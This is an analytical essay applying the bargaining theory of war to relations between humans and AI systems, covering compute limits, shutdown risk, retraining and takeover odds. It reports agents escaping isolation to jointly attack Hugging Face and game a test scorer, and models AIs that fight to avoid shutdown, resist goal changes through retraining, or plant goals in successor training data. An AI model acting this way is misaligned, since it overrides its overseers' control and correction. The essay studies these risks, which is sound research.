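Debs and Monteiro's argument about arming suggests that a limit on pace is most likely to last if cheating is easy to see. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had this advantage. It limited the total tonnage of battleships held by the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. A country also had to give two years' notice before leaving. Japan gave notice in 1934 and left at the end of 1936, so the others had time to plan their own building.

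Large data centres are also hard to hide because satellites can photograph them, but the photographs don't show what the computers inside are doing. A limit on the computing power used for a single training run would be difficult to check from outside. A limit on research done by AI would be harder still, because much of that research consists of a company's staff giving tasks to its own models. As AI does more of the work, progress depends more on this hidden activity. Anthropic says Claude already writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its systems.

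Amodei's answer is to put outside evaluators inside the companies. They would have access similar to an employee's, check whether the company followed its stated practices, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI followed. In the two-company example, if evaluators exposed cheating within weeks, the cheater would have less time to build a decisive lead.

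Mowshowitz thinks neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because each wants to protect its commercial secrets. He also doubts that the proposed risk reports would be hard for companies to manipulate, noting that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and keeps a separate policy of its own. A company can ask an evaluator it invited to leave, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Amodei's legislative proposals would legally require embedded evaluators, which would remove that weakness for American companies but not for Chinese ones.

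International limits would also need China's agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. He supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China and stopping rivals from stealing American models or copying them by training on their output. These measures would make it safer for American companies to slow down. But to China, the proposal looks like a request to accept second place permanently in return for an American promise not to exploit its lead, and Chinese leaders have the usual reason to doubt such a promise. China could more easily accept an agreement that limited both countries at similar levels, but the American government would find that harder to defend at home.

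### What it costs to keep a limit

A limit on capability stops the shift in power, but humans still have to guard the AI they have, a burden like the one Eisenhower feared in 1953. In the running example, the declining side would get 0.84 of each pie if the rising side stayed at 0.2 forever, compared with 0.64 from war. Guarding is worthwhile only if it uses less than the difference, 0.20 a round, which is the amount war would destroy. If stopping the AI would destroy only a fiftieth of each pie, humans should not use more than a fiftieth on guarding it, unless the AI produces enough to make up for the extra.

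The cost of enforcing a ceiling may also rise every year. Suppose training a model at the permitted limit costs $1 billion today, and better chips and methods halve that cost each year. After ten years it would cost about $1 million. An agreement that began with a handful of companies would then have to cover thousands of organisations, any of which could exceed the limit for a little more money.

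If a ceiling on capability failed, it could cause the kind of jump it was meant to prevent, because chips and research methods would keep improving while companies held their models back. If AI's potential chance of winning a conflict rose by 10 percentage points a year during a three-year freeze, lifting the freeze could raise its actual chance by 30 points at once, more than the 25-point limit for patient sides that would lose a fifth of the value in a fight. Humans who expected the freeze to end this way would have reason to shut AI systems down beforehand. A ceiling that rose slowly would cause a smaller jump if it failed.

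Any such limit is itself a human promise. Anthropic adopted its pledge to pause in 2023 and dropped it less than three years later. A law would be harder to abandon, but a later government could repeal it. So neither humans nor an AI that had accepted a deal because of the limit could rely on it lasting for the decades that the calculations above require.

Slower progress would help with one problem facing a single model, the risk of being replaced. In Saklakov's model, an AI with a 10% chance of seizing control tries only if its risk of shutdown exceeds about 9% per period. If developers replace their models after six months on average, the risk is about 17% a month, and the AI tries. If they wait a year, the risk is about 8%, and the AI does better to cooperate. Developers would also have more time to study each model and complete any deal with it before the next one arrived.

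But a misaligned model would also have more time to find an opportunity. If the chance of one appearing were 1% a month, the model would have a 6% chance of finding one in six months of use and an 11% chance in a year. Keeping a model in use for longer helps developers only if they spend the time looking for misalignment. If they had a 5% chance of detecting it each month, their chance of finding it would rise from 26% over six months to 46% over a year.

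## Where does a theory about states stop fitting humans and AI?

All the calculations about how slowly AI must advance assume that the bargaining model describes humans and AI reasonably well. Fearon and Powell built it for states, which exist independently of each other, keep roughly the same aims for years, have governments that can sign treaties, and answer to no common court. An AI company and its AI differ from states on all these points. Some of these differences weaken the commitment problem and others worsen it.

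### One side builds the other

Developers choose what a model learns, what each copy sees, how many copies run and when to delete them, whereas a state cannot decide how its rival thinks.

In Fearon's account, a state can mislead a rival about its own strength. A developer can also mislead a model about the model's strength, and a model that knows this may distrust even a truthful developer. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of winning a fight that would destroy 2% of the value at stake. The model should accept any share above about 2% of that value, and its developers should be willing to give up to about 4%. If the model suspects that the developers have hidden its strength and puts its chance of winning at 10%, it will want about 10% of the value. No offer can satisfy both sides, even though the developers told the truth.

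Redwood Research thinks companies have good reasons to keep models uncertain about some things. A model with false ideas about weapons is harder to misuse, and one that is confused about its safety measures has more trouble evading them. The company could tell the model that some of what it has learned on these subjects is false, without saying which parts. That would be more honest than deceiving it, but this kind of uncertainty raised the model's demand in the example. A company may have to choose between hiding a model's odds from it and persuading it to accept a modest offer.

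States can check a rival's claims with spies, diplomats and satellites, while a model mostly depends on channels that its developers run. One idea is to have a few trusted people prove their identity to the model with a secret cryptographic key. Redwood Research knows of no method that would let a language model check such a proof by itself. The model would need outside tools, and humans could tamper with those too.

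Developers can also repeat a negotiation, which no government could do at Munich. They could offer slightly more to each of a thousand copies of a model until they found the least it would accept, and then keep nearly all of the gains from avoiding conflict. But if the model expected this, every copy might refuse low offers, so the developers would learn how it bargains but not necessarily the least it would settle for.

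### Goals that training can change

Training that fully aligned an AI with humans would leave nothing to bargain about, but partial alignment may not be enough. In Mohseni's model, an AI gives some weight to human welfare and the rest to its own goal. Suppose, as in the earlier example from that paper, that AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, and that the AI no longer needs humans, has nothing to fear from them and can dictate the terms. If a unit of resources produces one unit of what the AI wants, the AI has to give human welfare a weight of at least 40% for humans to stay as well off as before AI. If the AI becomes ten times as capable, the weight has to be at least 87%, and at a hundred times it has to be at least 98.5%. The exact figures depend on how one measures the two sides' gains, as Mohseni warns. But under any of these measures, the required weight rises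 with the AI's capability as long as the AI always wants more resources, so a small flaw in its goals matters more as it improves.

An AI has a reason to resist if training might change its goals. In the running example, where a fight destroys a fifth of every pie and δ is 0.9, a model with a 5% chance of winning expects 0.4 from fighting, which is worth the same as a permanent share of 0.04. If training has a 20% chance in each round of replacing the model's goals, and the model's share then serves the new goals, the model needs about 0.11 of each pie for as long as its present goals last to do as well as it would by fighting. Humans need not give up more in total, because the share comes back to them if the new goals are human ones.

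A stronger model is harder to satisfy. With a 30% chance of winning, it expects 2.4 from fighting. If the risk of retraining is above about 35% per round, getting the whole pie every round until its goals change is worth less than 2.4, so it fights. Humans would be better off promising not to retrain it, but they are the rising side here, and the model cannot hold them to the promise. This is the same commitment problem that states face, except that the model fears a change of goals rather than a military defeat.

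### Who can sign for each side?

The bargaining model treats each side as a single actor. Powell's example of two rival factions relaxes this assumption for a state, but a state still has a government that can make commitments in its name, and humanity has no such government.

A company that promises a model a share of future resources can commit only itself. Suppose the promise will hold only if five bodies all respect it, such as the company, its future owners, the courts, the national government and a foreign government with power over the assets. If each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the model has about a 59% chance of receiving its share. The company cannot raise that chance much by being more honest.

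Human groups also have a commitment problem with each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure other countries if its AI systems let it easily overpower them, since those countries might otherwise consider a preventive war. One proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how American models behave. According to the paper, however, current training methods sometimes fail to produce the behaviour developers intend, and nobody can yet reliably prove to another country how an AI system will act. Reassuring a rival state would therefore require solving part of the alignment problem first.

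Mohseni points out that if an AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the second party to the bargain is whoever controls it. The theory of war would then apply directly, since the conflict would be between groups of people.

For AI, the opposite question is whether many separate systems could act together at all. Goldstein gives two replies to the objection that AI systems have no government and so cannot fight a war. First, they might form a government in stages, with AI workers beginning with a strike, then pooling money for research that benefits them all, voting online, and eventually paying for their own protection and taxing one another. Second, they might not need a government, because most wars today are civil wars, and loosely organised groups can fight as guerrillas.

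There is now some evidence that AI agents can cooperate without being told to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Two of the three work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other during a test of their hacking skills, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assignment. Some agents handed out work and others recruited volunteers. Some ran experiments that would give the group useful information but would probably make them fail their own task.

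This weakens the argument that AI systems would need a government before they could act together. But cooperation was unusually easy for these agents. Many had been given impossible tasks in the same test, so these agents shared the goal of fooling its automated scorer. They did not have to agree on how to divide any gains, or keep a promise for more than a few days. Even so, their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the records because there were so many.

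The incident shows how hard it might be to bargain with such a group. The busiest early coordinator sent roughly a tenth of the assignments while it was active, so it could not have promised that the others would stop. An AI that behaves as if it had different goals in different conversations poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Humans could reach an agreement with one copy and find that the next does not keep to it, much as a new model may not accept its predecessor's deals.

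Goldstein borrows an example from Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets holds off a mob of twenty because its members cannot coordinate a rush. He suggests building AI systems with many different designs so that they would find coordination equally hard. This could make a joint attack much less likely. Suppose a takeover needs at least eight of ten systems to join, and each has a 60% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the attempt has about a 17% chance of getting enough systems. If they are copies that all decide alike, it has a 60% chance. But variety would also make a general settlement harder to reach, because an offer that persuaded one copy would probably persuade the others, while systems with different designs might respond differently.

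### When fighting is cheap

The bargaining range is only as wide as the fraction of value that a fight destroys, and shutting down an early model destroys little. At the other extreme, an AI far stronger than humans might also win while losing almost nothing.

For this reason, Goldstein limits his argument to a wide "middle" range of AI capability. He compares the upper end to people stepping on ant-hills, where no one needs a theory of bargaining to explain why the people don't negotiate with the ants. The table applies the model's formulas to three illustrative cases.

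| AI's chance of winning | Value a fight destroys | Shares for the AI that both prefer to a fight | What humans keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.32 to 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| 99% | 2% | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

The formulas still work in the first and last rows, but they aren't very informative there. In the first, humans can shut the model down, and they would bargain only if they wanted its help or information. In the last, a peaceful bargain exists but leaves humans almost nothing. In Mohseni's model, humans can avoid that outcome if the AI gives enough weight to their welfare. If it gives their welfare no weight and no longer needs them, they have to rely on the damage they could do. In that case, if the AI can produce four times as much as humans could with the same resources, humans can stay as well off as before only if they could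 destroy more than a quarter of what the AI could produce.

The period in which either side could plausibly win might be short. Suppose the odds of an AI victory double every six months. The chance would then take a little over four years to rise from 1 in 20 to 19 in 20. If the odds doubled every two months, it would take 17 months. A state facing a rising rival has often had decades.

When humans can shut a model down with little loss, this also affects its behaviour before that range begins. Saklakov found that a higher risk of shutdown makes confrontation more attractive to an AI, so visible preparations to switch it off could provoke the confrontation they were meant to prevent. A state that expects to be attacked has the same incentive, but it can usually hope to survive the attack.

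### A court that belongs to one side

Political scientists call the absence of any authority above states "anarchy". Early AI systems do not operate under anarchy, because they run on computers that companies own, in countries with courts and police.

Powell lists anarchy as only one of several reasons why two sides may be unable to commit, so his argument does not require it. A court solves the problem only if it can hold both sides to their promises. Human institutions can restrict an AI that breaks an agreement, at least while they control its computers, but the AI has no standing to sue a company that fails to pay it.

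Even a court that enforces contracts only half the time could make a company keep its promise to a model. Suppose a company owes a model 3, and there is a 20% chance that later models will learn of a default and refuse deals worth 10 to the company. The expected cost of defaulting is 2, so the company defaults. If there were also a 50% chance that a court would make it pay the 3 plus a penalty of 1, the expected cost would rise to 4, and the company would pay. But to rely on the court, the model would have to believe that human judges would rule for an AI against a human company, and that no legislature would change the law first.

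Control over enforcement could also pass from humans to AI. If AI systems came to manage court records, police computers and the networks that data centres run on, humans might keep formal authority but lose the ability to enforce a judgment. An AI that had accepted limits because humans could enforce them would then have much less reason to keep to them.

### Limits that both sides can recognise

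States at war often limit how they fight. They spare some cities, stay on one side of a border, or avoid using poison gas. Schelling argued that such limits hold because both sides notice them without negotiating. He called these conspicuous solutions focal points. For example, if several people each secretly choose a number above 0 and win a prize for choosing the same one, most choose 1.

Goldstein treats a limited war as a problem of coordination, with these payoffs:

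| | Other side fights without limits | Other side keeps to limits |
|---|---|---|
| You fight without limits | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| You keep to limits | 0 | 0.4 |

Each side does best if both keep to limits, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. Holding back is worthwhile for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. A focal point gives both sides that confidence.

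Goldstein thinks humans and AI would lack most of the focal points that states use to limit war. A general-purpose AI might do office work one day and fight the next, so there would be no clear class of AI civilians to spare in return for sparing human ones. AI systems may control no territory, and their data centres may be inside human cities, where they would be hard to attack without killing people. Tit for tat, the usual way to enforce a limit, needs a response that resembles the original offence, but humans could not answer a biological attack in kind because biological weapons do not affect software.

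Models trained on human writing would know what a city or a border means to people, so they should have little trouble recognising a limit. A more serious problem is that the same limit would protect one side much more than the other. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry in advance, for example by separating civilian AI systems from military ones or giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish a price list for attacks. A list for humans and AI might match each human city to a cluster of AI computers. But an AI with copies in a hundred clusters would lose only a hundredth of its capacity if one were destroyed, while a city's inhabitants would lose their lives. The list would have to account for what each side valued, and humans might not know what the AI valued.

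Missing focal points mainly affect how destructive a war would be after it started. In the bargaining model, the prospect of a more destructive war could make war less likely. If a limited war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake and an unlimited war would destroy half, the one-round shift in power needed to rule out any credible bargain between very patient sides rises from 25 percentage points to 100. This deterrent effect depends on both sides bearing the damage. If an unlimited war would ruin human cities but leave the AI's computers running, the prospect of it would make humans more willing to concede and do little to restrain the AI.

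### A minority in someone else's state

A war between two countries may be the wrong comparison for an AI system that works inside human institutions. Goldstein himself suggests that humans and AI might resemble two ethnic groups in one country. In 1998 Fearon applied the idea of a commitment problem to ethnic conflict. The majority that controls the government of a newly independent state may promise to treat a minority fairly, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it has built up an army and police.

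In the running example, suppose the minority has a 30% chance of winning if it rebels now, which is worth 2.4, and a 5% chance after the new state has consolidated its power. If the majority makes the offers, it will then leave the minority 0.04 of each pie. Even with the whole first pie, the minority gets only 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.36 by waiting, so it rebels. A guarantee of about 0.16 of each later pie would prevent the rebellion, but someone would have to enforce it.

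The relationship between a minority and the majority that governs it fits a single model and its developers better than a war between states does. The model and its developers share computers, the developers make the rules, and their control over that model tends to grow with time. The comparison also directs attention to guarantees, such as a legal trustee, rather than to the balance of military strength. But a minority usually has land and members who know each other, and sometimes has allies abroad. A model has few of these, and its developers can replace it.

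AI systems as a group are more like a minority that is growing quickly and may one day outnumber the majority. The majority controls the government now but is the declining side, so it has reason to restrict the minority before the minority grows further, and the minority has reason to expect this. Neither Fearon's original two-state model nor the usual picture of a permanent minority captures both the majority's current control of the government and its decline.

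Ethnic conflict also involves causes that the bargaining model leaves out. Goldstein cites research in which groups that had lived together peacefully turned violent because they suddenly feared losing safety or status. Fast gains in AI capability could produce such fear. Politicians might also find it convenient to blame AI systems for lost jobs and attack them. Neither cause requires a rational calculation about future bargaining power, so either could lead to conflict even where the model predicts peace. Both apply more clearly to humans, since nobody knows whether an AI would react to a threat similarly.

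Mohseni takes a different comparison from biology. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Most of their genes moved into the host cell's nucleus, which gave the host control over them. People likewise control the breeding of domesticated animals. These very unequal partnerships last because one side has great influence over how the other reproduces. Developers have this kind of control over AI models today, since they decide which ones to copy.

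To keep the AI population cooperative, developers, monitors and customers would together have to stop misaligned variants from spreading. Suppose a variant that keeps more resources for itself multiplies 10% faster per generation than an aligned one. They would have to remove more than about 9% of its copies in each generation to prevent it from gaining ground, or more than a third if it multiplied 50% faster. The population can become a less cooperative partner for humans even if no copy breaks a promise.

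### The four conditions

A defender of the bargaining model could accept most of these differences and reply that they don't affect the commitment problem. Powell's argument needs only four conditions, none of which involves armies, borders or governments. The table shows whether each condition holds for a model that its developers can still shut down, and for AI systems in Goldstein's middle range that have escaped that control.

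| Condition | A model its developers control | AI systems beyond easy control |
|---|---|---|
| The sides cannot commit to future divisions | Half true, since humans can restrict the model but it cannot hold them to a promise | True |
| Each side can use power to lock in a share | True of the developers, mostly false of the model | True |
| Using power wastes part of what there is to divide | Barely true, unless the model is very useful | True, and the waste could be very large |
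| The balance of power shifts over time | True, against the model | True, against humans |

The defence succeeds for the right-hand column but is much weaker for the left-hand one, which describes the models that most proposed deals concern. A model that cannot lock in anything has no bargaining power in this sense. Developers may still want to pay it for information, but that is more like rewarding a witness than signing a peace treaty.

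The reply is stronger if "fighting" includes any wasteful way of locking in an advantage. Powell cites research on how a political party that expects to lose office may write its policy into rigid rules that make an agency work worse but are hard for the next government to undo. Both parties might prefer a flexible agency and a promise of moderation, but the next government could break the promise. Humans who expect to lose power to AI could similarly fix strict limits on AI systems while they still can, even if that meant giving up useful medicines or cheaper goods. A model that expects retraining could try to write its own goals into its successor's training data. Neither would look like a war, and both could happen well before any AI had a realistic chance of winning one.
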